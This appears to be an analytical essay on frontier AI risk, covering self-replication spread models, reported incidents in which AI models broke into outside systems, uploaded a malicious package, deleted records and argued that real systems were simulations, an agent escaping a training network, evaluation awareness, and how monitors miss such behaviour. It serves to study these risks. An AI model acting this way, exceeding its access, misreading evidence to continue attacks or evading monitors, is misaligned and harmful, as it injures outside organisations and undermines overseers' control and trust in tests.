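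A failure can also depend on the safeguard itself. Developers often monitor an agent by reading the reasoning it writes before it acts, and OpenAI points out that a model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that doesn't. If a developer trained a model to avoid whatever the monitor flags, the model might learn to stop cheating or just to stop writing about it. The monitor would raise fewer alarms either way, so the developer couldn't tell from the monitor alone which had happened.

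The number of attempts matters even if the barriers are independent. OpenAI set 10,000 agents to work together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question in the mathematics of fluids. If that many agents each tested the three barriers a hundred times, they would make a million attempts, and on average one would succeed.

### A simple model of spread

Suppose each running copy of a model leads on average to R further copies before somebody stops it. One copy then leads to R copies in the next generation, R² in the one after that, and so on. When R is below 1, the total including the original is

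1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R)

The total is 2 copies if R is 0.5, 10 if R is 0.9, and 100 if R is 0.99. If R is above 1, the total grows without limit. When R is 1.2, the twentieth generation has about 38 copies, and about 225 copies have existed by then.

A modest change in detection speed can therefore determine whether an outbreak grows or dies out. If each copy produces a new one every five days and defenders remove it after six, R is 1.2. If they remove it after four and a half days, R is 0.9 and the outbreak dies out after about ten copies.

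These figures are averages, and luck matters more when there are few copies. If copies appear and disappear at random but at steady rates, a single escaped copy with an R of 1.2 has a five-in-six chance that its line will die out. A handful of failed escapes would therefore be weak evidence that R is below 1. But R would not stay at 1.2 forever, because suitable machines would run out and defenders who recognised one copy could search for the rest.

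For software, R depends heavily on access to chips. A model as large as Kimi K3 needs ten or more data-centre accelerators, which are rare, expensive and usually monitored by whoever pays to run them. A small model can run on far more machines but is less able to break into them. Falling costs weaken this protection, because each year's small models can do more than the previous year's.

An agent that could earn or steal enough money might rent chips instead of hacking into them. The time each copy has to reproduce then depends on how quickly someone detects it. The owner of a data centre may notice a missing accelerator within minutes, but few people check what their television box is computing.

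The same calculation applies to a nuclear chain reaction, where R is the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. Operators hold R at 1 in a steadily running reactor, and in a bomb it is well above 1. But the reaction happens only inside the fissile material and can't spread to uranium stored in another country. In a bomb, it ends almost at once because the material blows apart.

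### Tests of self-replication

*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) uses a fairly demanding definition of self-replication. The AI system must plan and carry out, without human help, the creation of a separate, running copy of itself with the same functionality on a device it can already access. Copying the file isn't enough, because the copy must start up and respond to instructions. Success shows that one step of reproduction is possible, but it provides little evidence about R, since the system has access to the device from the start and nobody is trying to stop it.

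Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, warn that small models may be only months away from being able to spread across household devices such as smart ovens and television boxes. They think the number of copies might double only every few days, but that defenders would struggle to stop the spread because switching off any one machine would leave the others running. Unlike an ordinary computer worm, such a model could also work out how to use a device that nobody had prepared it for. In their tests, a model with 9 billion weights got itself running on eight of the nine types of hardware.

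The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) reports that Zhou and Freeman ran a model with 26 billion weights across 15 television boxes, which together produced 0.39 tokens a second. It also reports that GLM-5.2 was the only open-weight model to complete the whole copying cycle in a closed network of eight simulated devices, and that it reached all eight in four out of five trials.

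The television boxes show how slow such a replicator might be. At 0.39 tokens a second, the model would write about 34,000 tokens a day, or roughly 25,000 words. Each copy would need 15 boxes, all of which the model would have to capture first.

Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the operating system Rocky Linux, objected that the experiments involved no self-replication, no hacking and no agency. He has a point about the network test, because the simulated devices had no login protection and were too small to hold the model that directed the copying, which ran on a separate server. Under the 2025 definition this wasn't self-replication, because no copy had the functionality of that model.

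Zhou and Freeman acknowledge both limits and call the result an upper bound on success in the real world. They say that models with up to 30 billion weights can already do many of the individual steps but make mistakes when combining them. They forecast that small models will match GLM-5.2's ability by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. A replicator would then no longer need a separate server, but we still wouldn't know how it would fare against devices with passwords and owners trying to remove it. The tests are good evidence that the technical obstacles are shrinking, but nobody has yet measured R in realistic conditions.

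### Models that entered real systems

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had entered other organisations' systems without permission. All four happened during hacking exercises in which a model had to retrieve a hidden piece of text from a target machine. The models were told they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left them connected. They were also running without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic builds into its products.

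Claude Mythos 5 behaved worst, uploading a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database. At one point it tried to pay for a phone number it needed to open an email account. When that failed, it found a free email service. An ordinary worm would have stopped when the purchase failed, unless its author had foreseen the problem.

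Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abort its task. An internal research model stopped after identifying its target as real, but when Anthropic reran it from earlier points in the record, it usually continued.

Anthropic first described these incidents as close to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It later decided that it had relied too heavily on these statements. Other instances of Mythos 5 that saw the individual results without the history were much more likely to conclude that a real system had produced them. When Anthropic edited the record to make the internet look more real, Mythos 5 continued the attack and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.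 Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way justifies continuing.

The same reasoning would also have defeated a second barrier. When Anthropic tested its newer monitors on the incidents, it found that those that review a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because they too accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated. But the filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents that Anthropic studied in depth, and Anthropic's new live monitors reliably caught the same kinds of behaviour.

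The harm was small, though some companies lost records. The models stuck to the exercises they had been given and never hid what they were doing. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no other incident as serious. These incidents did far less damage than a reactor accident or an epidemic, so a case for catastrophic risk would have to rest on what more capable models might do.

Later models behaved better in tests. In a simulated repeat of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Help Net Security reported in November 2026 on another test, in which Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox (a restricted environment). Mythos 5.2 used files or login details from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. Mythos 5.2's output also more often includes suspicions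 that it is being tested, so its behaviour in real use may differ. Even at a rate of 3.1%, a thousand runs in equally weak sandboxes would produce about 31 breaches.

### OpenAI's training pause

On 20 September 2026 an OpenAI agent was practising search tasks in a training run. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that the agent was supposed to use only a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the network's filtering and contacted a public chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but stopping the job took two and a half hours. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) attributes the delay to a failed kill switch.

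OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, its second halt in three months (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Condon also described agents that had overstepped their instructions on American government websites over the summer. In one case, agents took already public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere. The agency said the agents had seen nothing confidential.

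OpenAI admitted that its safety case, the structured argument for why the training was safe, had "assumed that the model could not access the live internet". It had also assumed that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The network barrier failed but the monitoring worked, so the layered defences partly succeeded. The agent only sent questions to a chatbot, but a more dangerous agent could have done a great deal in two and a half hours.

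OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the changes. Frontier models now train without an internet connection, and OpenAI uses teams of its strongest models to keep testing the barriers. A central system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, even if the researcher's own program has no way to stop it. In the spread model, this would greatly shorten the life of a copy on OpenAI's machines once somebody had noticed it, but it wouldn't affect a copy that had already reached someone else's machines.

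Like the Hugging Face break-in, the September escape supports the few-sites claim, because no customer had used the unfinished model and only OpenAI could stop it.

### Is deception an engineering problem?

In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss. They accept that leading models have shown some deception, but describe it as "a mere engineering problem, albeit an important one".

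They argue that organisations extend trust gradually. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owner would shut it down and redesign it, long before anybody let a similar system make important decisions. AI companies do work in stages. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from isolated research to use by staff, and another before public release.

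But gradual deployment limits only the access that people grant, and the models in these incidents gained access without permission. Shutting down and redesigning models can also take a while. Anthropic's checks before release did not reveal that Mythos 5 had problems this serious, and the company did not discover the January incident involving Opus 4.6 until August.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that defenders have an advantage because they can examine the system's internals. Anthropic's investigation supports this to some extent. Its researchers could restart a model from any point in the record, change one piece of evidence and see what it did next, which nobody can do with a laboratory leak or a disloyal employee. They learned less from the internals, which Anthropic says weakly suggest that Mythos 5's statements sometimes differed from its internal state. Anthropic found no single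 root cause of the biased reasoning.

The improvement from Mythos 5 to its successors is the best evidence for the engineering view. Anthropic found that adding more alignment exercises to a model's training reduced biased reasoning, so developers can make progress on the problem without fully understanding it.

Engineering problems, including reactor safety, can still be hard, and a developer may not solve them before the next model is ready. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It treats full safety cases only as an ideal and concedes that they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. In its November account, OpenAI added that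 developers can't yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm during research.

The evidence also doesn't confirm the most frightening version of the opposing view, in which a deceptive system behaves well until it has enough power and then turns on its operators. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no coordination between agents. OpenAI's agents did coordinate in July by leaving one another messages, but they were still in the middle of a hacking evaluation. The incidents look more like reckless work on an assigned task than patient deception. However, a patiently deceptive system would leave less evidence, so this counts only weakly against the theory.

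Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if it may turn out to be zero once people know more. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth until further measurements settled the matter. By this definition, the risk that AI systems will take harmful actions nobody asked for is no longer speculative, since they have done so several times. Whether such actions could become catastrophic is still uncertain and depends on whether developers fix each model's faults faster than new abilities make the remaining faults more dangerous.

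### Helping to build the next model

An AI system can write the software that trains its successor, run the experiments and check the results, whereas a nuclear weapon can't help design a better one. The nearest nuclear counterpart is the breeder reactor, which produces more fissile material than it consumes, but people still have to extract that material and decide what to do with it.

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argued that developers of AI that could automate AI research should take strong security measures long before release, as governments already require for dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology. An agent working inside a company might sabotage research, copy its weights outside the company or persuade people to help it. Tests run just before release would come too late to catch this. In January 2025 these were mostly predictions. By November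 2026, OpenAI's staff were using new models with access to the company's source code, internal messages and computing infrastructure before the public could use them. OpenAI describes that step as a major change in risk.

The formula from the spread model also gives a rough idea of how AI research might speed up. Suppose each unit of improvement in AI's research ability leads to r further units. The total gain is then twice the original advance when r is 0.5, and ten times when r is 0.9. If r stayed above 1, each advance would lead to a larger one until something else ran out, such as chips or time for experiments. Nobody knows what r is, and it may fall as the easier discoveries are used up. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the possibility of a sudden takeoff, but their argument about slow adoption is weaker here, because AI developers can use AI in their own research without waiting for hospitals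 and factories to reorganise.

Developers also depend on AI to check other AI. In its search for further incidents, Anthropic used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts that an initial scan had flagged. There was no practical alternative to using a model, since one person working nonstop at a minute per transcript would need more than 17 years. But an earlier AI-assisted search had missed a whole set of transcripts, including those of the fourth incident. If a model and its monitor share a blind spot, the monitor may miss the behaviour it is meant to catch, and a model trained with that monitor's help may inherit the fault.

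Narayanan and Kapoor suggest using simpler, more reliable AI systems to oversee more capable ones. This might reduce shared blind spots, but a simpler monitor could also be easier to trick into treating everything as a simulation.

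## Do biosafety levels fit hazards found only after training?

A biologist chooses a laboratory before starting work with a virus, but the developer of a frontier model has to do much of the risky work first, because it finds out what the model can do by training and testing it. Despite this difference, Anthropic adopted the idea of safety levels from biology in 2023 and has been revising it since.

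### How laboratories choose containment

American laboratories follow a manual called *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* (BMBL). The CDC and the NIH, two federal health agencies, published its sixth edition in 2020. The Wadsworth Center, New York State's public health laboratory, teaches the manual's method in five steps. Staff first assess the organism, including how readily it infects people and how severe the disease is, and choose an initial biosafety level. Second, they assess the planned procedures, because a needle or a centrifuge creates dangers that a sealed tube does not. Third, they set the final level and add any extra precautions. Fourth, they check the skill of the staff and the condition of the safety equipment. Fifth, they have knowledgeable people review the plan. Stony Brook University tells its researchers to assess the risks before work begins and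 again whenever procedures change.

Biologists also sort organisms into four risk groups by how dangerous they are to people, while a biosafety level describes the laboratory's precautions. St. Olaf College's *Risk Groups* explains that the two correlate but are not the same. The World Health Organization (WHO) changed its guidance because, according to the fourth edition of its *Laboratory Biosafety Manual*, its earlier tiers had misled people into thinking that an organism's risk group directly determines the laboratory's level. WHO now asks laboratories to judge each case by the organism, the procedure and the competence of the staff. WHO notes that a vial of blood containing Ebola virus poses no risk to staff until they come into contact with the blood. It also uses the virus that causes Covid-19 to show that one organism can need several kinds of containment, since people can do a rapid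 test outside a laboratory, while growing the live virus calls for heightened precautions.

The American manual kept its four levels, but its sixth edition puts more emphasis on assessing risk, according to Tradeline's *Latest BMBL Edition Offers Enhanced Guidelines for Biosafety Facilities* (2022). Michigan State University notes that the new edition dropped "should" and "must" from its recommendations, and tells staff that "there are no BMBL police". WHO had largely given up fixed tiers, and the American manual had loosened its own, about three years before Anthropic adopted numbered levels for AI.

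Laboratories also receive material that nobody has identified. A hospital can't know in advance what is in a tube of blood, so its staff handle every tube as though it might carry HIV or hepatitis. When information is too limited for a clear judgement, the American manual advises laboratories to consider extra safeguards until they have more data. It also warns against needless precautions, which cost money and may tempt staff to get around the necessary ones. Uncertainty can raise an organism's classification too. In *Risk Assessment and Mitigation*, Ethiopia's Ministry of Health places the covid-19 virus in Risk Group 3 rather than 2 because of its moderate fatality rate and because of unknowns such as the infectious dose and the animals that harbour it.

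An unidentified specimen usually contains something familiar, and the patient's symptoms and travel history give the laboratory a good idea of what to expect. A new frontier model resembles its predecessor, which helps its developer predict its hazards, but the developer built it to do things the predecessor couldn't.

### Train first, classify later

AI developers usually train a model, test it, decide how dangerous it is and then apply the matching safeguards. The hazard may therefore exist before anyone has classified it, as if a laboratory grew an organism to find out what it was.

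This matters more because modern training involves running the model as an agent with tools, so some of the riskiest procedures take place before anyone has assigned a level. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation and, in September, reached the internet during training. The weights also need protection from theft throughout this period, so the developer has to decide how much security they need before it knows how dangerous a stolen copy would be.

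Before training starts, developers do know what the last model could do and how much more compute and data the new one will get, so they can choose safeguards by assuming the new model will be somewhat more dangerous than the old one. This approach fails when an ability improves faster than the developer assumed, as Z.ai says happened with hacking in GLM-5.3.

### Anthropic's levels from 2023 to 2026

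Anthropic (2023) published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September, with AI Safety Levels "modeled loosely" on the American biosafety levels. ASL-1 was for systems that plainly posed no risk of catastrophe, such as a program that only plays chess. ASL-2 was for Claude 2 and its contemporaries, which showed early signs of dangerous abilities but were too unreliable to add much risk. ASL-3 was for models that substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of an ability to replicate on their own. The company used "catastrophe" to mean something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It left ASL-4 undefined and promised to define it before training any ASL-3 model.

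An early criticism was that the designers of biosafety levels could name real pathogens for each tier, whereas Anthropic's higher tiers had to be speculative. Anthropic conceded this in the policy, and compared its task to "building the airplane while flying it". Outsiders can look up the containment that Ebola requires and check whether a laboratory provides it, but they have no such standard for a model that nobody has built.

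The 2023 policy did try to follow the biosafety order, in which containment comes first. Anthropic promised to have ASL-3 security in place before training an ASL-3 model, and to pause training if tests showed that a model was approaching a level Anthropic wasn't ready for. If a model had already passed the next level, staff would lock down the weights immediately and consider deleting them. The level depended on the model's knowledge and abilities, regardless of whether it refused harmful requests, because a thief could almost certainly remove the refusals for less than 1% of the cost of training.

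Each major revision then loosened the levels. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records that from October 2024 "ASL" referred only to sets of safeguards, no longer to models, and separate capability thresholds determined when a model needed them. In March 2025 the company dropped its promise to define each level before reaching the one below, because dangerous abilities "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". This problem is more basic than speculation, because a model can have dangerous abilities in biology but not in automating research, and a single level would overstate one danger or understate the other.

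Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which took effect that May, required the company to treat a model as having passed a threshold if it could not show that the model was far enough below it. Biologists treat unidentified specimens with similar caution. Anthropic applied this reasoning within days, when it activated the ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4 although it had not established that the model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The same month, it also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. It argued that many people were more likely to gain unguarded access through a jailbreak than through an employee stealing the weights.

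Anthropic (2026) later judged that ASL-3 had been feasible at a reasonable cost and had pushed the company to build better filters. Its larger hope was that it would be clear when a model crossed a threshold, and that the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act. Instead it ended up in a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial that it supported also gave ambiguous results. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

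Version 3 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, stopped listing safeguards for future levels such as ASL-4. Anthropic calls such lists "overly rigid" and now asks what argument a developer should be able to make that its systems are safe. The policy still uses "ASL-3" as a name for protections that existing models already have. The protections against chemical and biological misuse include filters, exemptions for trusted users, rewards for people who find jailbreaks, and security for the model weights. The current version is 3.4, in force since July (Anthropic, 2026). A public log of revisions up to May records changes to thresholds, wording and outside review, but no return of the levels (Anthropic, 2026).

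Anthropic and WHO both moved from fixed tiers towards case-by-case judgement, but they faced different problems. WHO's assessors begin with facts about the organism, such as how it spreads, how much of it causes an infection and whether a treatment exists, and case-by-case judgement lets them use those facts better. An AI developer that replaces a list with an argument often lacks comparable facts, so the result is harder for others to check. Anthropic accepts that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and says the best solution is probably for third parties to decide which arguments are adequate.

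Version 3 also turned the strictest measures into recommendations for the whole industry, and the company says it cannot commit to following them alone. In 2023 it had written that other companies' dangerous models would not make its own acceptable. It now argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. This argument has no real counterpart in biosafety, because a laboratory that works slowly does not make its neighbour's virus more dangerous. The argument may be correct, but it is also convenient for a company that wants to keep releasing models.

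### What a passed test is worth

A numerical example illustrates the zone of ambiguity. Suppose that 20 of every 100 new models would be dangerous without extra safeguards, and that a test catches 80% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones. Then 4 dangerous models and 72 safe ones pass, so a model that passes still has about a 5% chance of being dangerous. If the test catches only 40% of the dangerous models, 12 of them pass alongside the same 72 safe ones, and the chance rises to about 14%.

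In general, if p is the chance of danger before the test, s the share of dangerous models it catches and f the share of safe models it flags, then

P(dangerous | pass) = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

| Chance of danger before the test | Dangerous models caught | Chance of danger after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 5% |
| 20% | 40% | 14% |
| 50% | 80% | 18% |
| 50% | 40% | 40% |

The third row applies the better test to a more capable generation of models, half of which would be dangerous. A model that passes is still almost as likely to be dangerous as a first-generation model was before testing. A developer can therefore lose its grounds for reassurance even if its tests are no worse than before.

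Whether a 5% risk is acceptable depends on the stakes. If extra safeguards would prevent the harm entirely, a 5% risk justifies them when the harm is more than about 20 times as large as the burden they impose. At a 14% risk, the harm only has to be about seven times as large. For harm on the scale of an epidemic, passing either test would hardly justify leaving out a filter that inconveniences a few customers.

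If a second test is as good as the first and misses models for unrelated reasons, passing both lowers the risk from 20% to about 1%. If it misses the same models, the second pass adds nothing, so six virology quizzes may be little more informative than one.

These percentages are invented, and nobody knows the real value of s for the abilities that matter most. The maker of a diagnostic kit can test it on samples known to contain the virus, but AI developers have no collection of models known to be catastrophically dangerous. As a partial substitute, they can train a model to misbehave and check whether their methods detect the misbehavior. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) relies partly on the company's experience with adversarially designed training to argue that its models probably have no severe hidden misalignment. This evidence is useful, but a flaw that researchers put in on purpose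 may be easier to find than one that arose by accident.

### Why a dangerous model might pass

The simplest reason is that the testers didn't get the model to do its best. In its log entry for October 2024, Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model write out its reasoning or taking the best of several attempts. A model that solves a task on 10% of attempts looks weak if it gets one try, but it has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries, and one success is enough for an attacker who can recognise a working answer. Anthropic thought the risk that it had seriously underestimated its models was low, and it began to track such gaps.

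Refusals can also hide an ability. If a model refuses to help with a dangerous experiment, a careless tester may record that it is unable to. The 2023 policy warned about this kind of false negative. A thorough tester will use a version of the model that doesn't refuse.

An accurate test result can go out of date because further training can greatly improve a model's abilities, as it did with GLM-5.3's hacking. Anthropic tried to allow for this in 2025 by asking whether a model would stay below a threshold "absent surprising advances" in widely accessible methods of improving it. If a later test goes badly, the developer of a closed model can add safeguards, but a developer that has released its model's weights can't take them back.

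Developers also need to decide when to retest a model. In 2023 Anthropic planned to repeat its tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of progress that it proposed to track through indicators such as how accurately a model predicts text. Judging by Kaplan's later figures, this kind of trigger could have missed the gains between Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. The policy also sensibly required tests every three months, but Anthropic extended the interval to six months in 2024 because frequent deadlines had left its staff less time for thorough testing.

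The last reason has no parallel in microbiology. AI models increasingly work out that they are being studied. A virus can't do this, though it may behave differently in a dish than in a person. AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

A model can recognise a test without cheating on it, so we can't tell from the 96% how often the model's behaviour changed as a result. In the worst case, a dangerous model would behave well whenever it suspected a test. If it suspected one 96% of the time, the test would catch almost no dangerous models, and a pass would leave the risk almost as high as before. The problem mainly affects tests of what a model tends to do. Tests of what it can do are more robust, because a capable model has to hold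 back deliberately to fail them. Anthropic's August risk report lists as a limitation that its models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes.

More realistic tests would help but may not solve the problem for long, because a more capable model can detect subtler clues. Realism also matters because a habit of suspecting tests can make a model reckless as well as deceptively well behaved. In the break-ins that Anthropic studied, its models had mistaken real systems for simulations.

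### Forecasts and tests during training

Developers could restore the order that biologists use by predicting what a model will be able to do and choosing safeguards before training starts. The 2023 policy already required internal forecasts before each training run, but only to inform executives and the board, and the forecasts did not automatically trigger any action.

In November 2026 Anthropic based a formal decision on a forecast. One of its thresholds, on AI research, applies when AI helps to double the pace at which AI capabilities improve. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that an amended share prospectus of 10 November declared this threshold met because of what Anthropic expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had published its assessment that Mythos 5.2, its newest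 released model, did not itself meet the threshold.

There is good reason not to wait for measurements here, because benchmark scores reveal an acceleration in research only after it has happened. According to Zinner, the company admits in its prospectus that it has previously failed to notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. The hazard also comes from a whole research programme rather than any one model, so a scheme that assigns levels model by model might never detect it.

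Forecasts are harder for outsiders to check than test results. METR, which reviewed an unredacted version of the August risk report, calculated an acceleration of 1.97 times from the private figures, just short of a doubling. It thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. METR could at least examine the data in that dispute. For the November decision, Zinner notes, the public doesn't know which future models the company had in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them or when. An outside reviewer with access to the forecasts could reduce this problem, and a published record of past forecasts and results would show how far to trust new ones.

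Tests during training are a second way to learn about a hazard earlier. The 2023 policy combined them with a safety margin. Anthropic set its alarms to go off at about a sixth of the effective compute at which it expected real danger, and tested after every fourfold increase. Suppose a model falls just short of setting off the alarm at one test. By the next test, its effective compute has quadrupled, so it sets off the alarm, but it would still need 1.5 times as much to reach the danger point. If the true margin were threefold instead of sixfold, the model would become dangerous before that second test.

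The arithmetic is sound, but nobody could measure the margin. Anthropic acknowledged in 2024 that it had not designed its tests in one domain to provide a sixfold margin, and that it could not make confident predictions about such a margin with its techniques. It replaced the requirement with informal estimates. A partly trained model is also awkward to test because it hasn't been through the later stages that teach it to use its knowledge. Testers can first put a copy through a short version of those stages. This makes the results more informative but takes time, during which the main run either continues or waits.

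I would still expect tests during training to be worth their cost.

### Warning levels short of the threshold

Many thresholds describe a catastrophic outcome, such as a model enabling someone to make and use a biological weapon. Researchers can't ethically test that from start to finish, so they test parts of it with virology quizzes, plans graded by experts, or harmless laboratory tasks that novices attempt with and without the model. A company that wants to conclude that its model falls short of the threshold can always point to an untested step. It may do so in good faith, because the threshold does require evidence about every step.

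Intermediate warning levels would tie safeguards to partial evidence. A developer might commit in advance to stronger filters if novices using the model finished a harmless laboratory task in half the usual time, or if experts had to correct fewer than a certain number of errors in the model's plans. Either result would then trigger the filters automatically, which would leave the developer less room to reinterpret a result it doesn't like.

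Companies already take some precautions before a model reaches a threshold. Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 could significantly help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons but fell short of the company's threshold for novel ones, and it applied protective measures for both. This decision was cautious but voluntary, and another company with the same results could have chosen differently. Warning levels would commit companies to such precautions.

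In 2023, Anthropic's policy required ASL-3 safeguards for models that showed early signs of self-replication. A year later, Anthropic decided that abilities at that level did not need those safeguards, and turned the threshold into a checkpoint that would prompt further tests. A warning level set too low produces false alarms, and a company that has changed one threshold for good reasons will find it easier to change the next for bad ones. Adding more levels also creates more boundaries to be unsure about. But a mistake about a small step matters less than a mistake about a large one, because the developer adds or omits one safeguard instead of a whole set.

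### Containment until a model is understood

Under the rule for unknown specimens, a developer could instead treat each new frontier model as dangerous from the start of training and relax the restrictions as evidence came in. It would train the model without live internet access, let few employees use it, monitor everything the model did and guard the weights as closely as possible. Tests would no longer have to detect danger in time for someone to respond, because these precautions would already be in place.

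In the testing example, a dangerous model that passes the test is as dangerous as before, so passing once should not be enough to lift every restriction. The safeguards help most between the start of training and the first reliable result, when they protect against all 20 dangerous models in the hundred, including those that no test would have caught. However, the 80 safe models are also restricted during that time.

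NASA quarantined the first astronauts to return from the Moon and exposed mice, fish and plants to lunar material to see whether anything made them ill. The containment was imperfect, since a recovery swimmer opened Apollo 11's hatch in the Pacific before the crew had reached their quarantine quarters. NASA found nothing harmful and ended the quarantine after Apollo 14. Every sample came from the same Moon, so the results from earlier missions were evidence about later ones. But frontier models change, so finding nothing harmful in the last three is weaker evidence about the fourth.

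Parts of this approach are already in use. OpenAI now runs its frontier training without live internet access. After finding it increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed one of its research thresholds, Anthropic committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every new model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model had crossed that threshold. A report isn't a containment measure, but the commitment follows the same logic because it doesn't depend on tests that may be inconclusive.

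Containment by default is most burdensome where it interferes with research. An agent that learns to search the web from a stored copy may learn less than one that uses the live web, and engineers who must request access to a model will work more slowly. The American biosafety manual's warning applies here, since staff who find a rule pointless look for ways around it. Limiting the rule to models that may exceed anything already tested would spare most developers. A small model trained at a university, with abilities well within the known range, is closer to a familiar microbe.

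The default can also be only as strict as the available containment. A biologist worried about an unknown virus can take it to a BSL-4 laboratory, where containment has decades of practice behind it, but the strictest AI containment may not be strict enough. Anthropic cites a RAND report on protecting model weights that describes security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". For some models, then, the only full equivalent of maximum containment would be to delay training them.

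The rule also needs conditions for lifting the restrictions. If the developer keeps them until it understands the model, and its tests can't settle the question, they might never end, or might end when a competitor releases something similar. The developer could avoid this by stating before training what evidence would justify lifting each restriction, and by lifting them one at a time. For instance, vetted researchers might get access first, while the model still had no unsupervised access to the internet. Ideally, someone other than the developer would confirm that the evidence had been obtained, because the developer loses money each week it waits.

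On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause keeps new models from the public while the company learns more about them. It does not by itself restrict training or use inside the company, where an unclassified model first runs.

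## Can stronger defences replace limits on access?

Anthropic's pause in November rested on the idea that holding back a model gives safety work time to catch up. Most critics of the nuclear comparison are less confident in holding models back, because weights are easy to copy and costs keep falling. They would rather invest in resilience, a society's capacity to prevent, absorb and recover from harm wherever it starts. But a capability that is hard to contain may also be hard to defend against.

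### The nonproliferation plan

*Superintelligence Strategy* is by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI. They aim their nonproliferation plan at terrorists and small hostile states, whose behaviour is less predictable than that of great powers. (For great powers they propose deterrence, with each state ready to sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance.)

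The plan begins with controls on advanced chips. Sellers would need a licence that names the buyer, and officials would visit data centres to check that the chips were still there. Chips could also estimate their location and disable themselves in a prohibited country.

Under Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's proposal, companies would guard their model weights well enough to stop both well-funded terrorists and employees who want to release a model on principle. They don't expect companies to keep out the best state spies, and they think trying would drive away the foreign researchers American AI companies depend on. They worry less about theft by a rival power than about publication, which would give terrorists the weights too. They therefore want an international ban on publishing the weights of any model with the skills of an expert virologist.

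Finally, developers would train models to refuse dangerous requests, filter their inputs and outputs, and check customers' identities, so that a verified virologist could get help that an anonymous account could not. Governments would test these safeguards. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would rather hold developers legally liable than license them, because good practice changes too quickly for a licensing agency to keep up.

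Some people favour limits on access because they think attackers have the advantage in the cases that matter most. A new pathogen can spread long before anyone has a vaccine. Power and water systems often run for years with known flaws, because operators can't interrupt the service to install an update or because the software's maker has gone out of business. They would let a technology spread if it favours defenders, and restrict it if it favours attackers and could cause a catastrophe. If it favours attackers but the harm would stay local, they consider it debatable whether to restrict it.

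The rule is sensible, but it is easier to apply to a technology with one main use. A frontier model might help defenders more than attackers in browser security but help attackers more in virology. Unless its developer can separate those abilities, a government has to restrict the whole model because of the most dangerous one.

All three parts of the plan lose most of their force once somebody publishes the weights of a dangerous model.

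### The case for resilience

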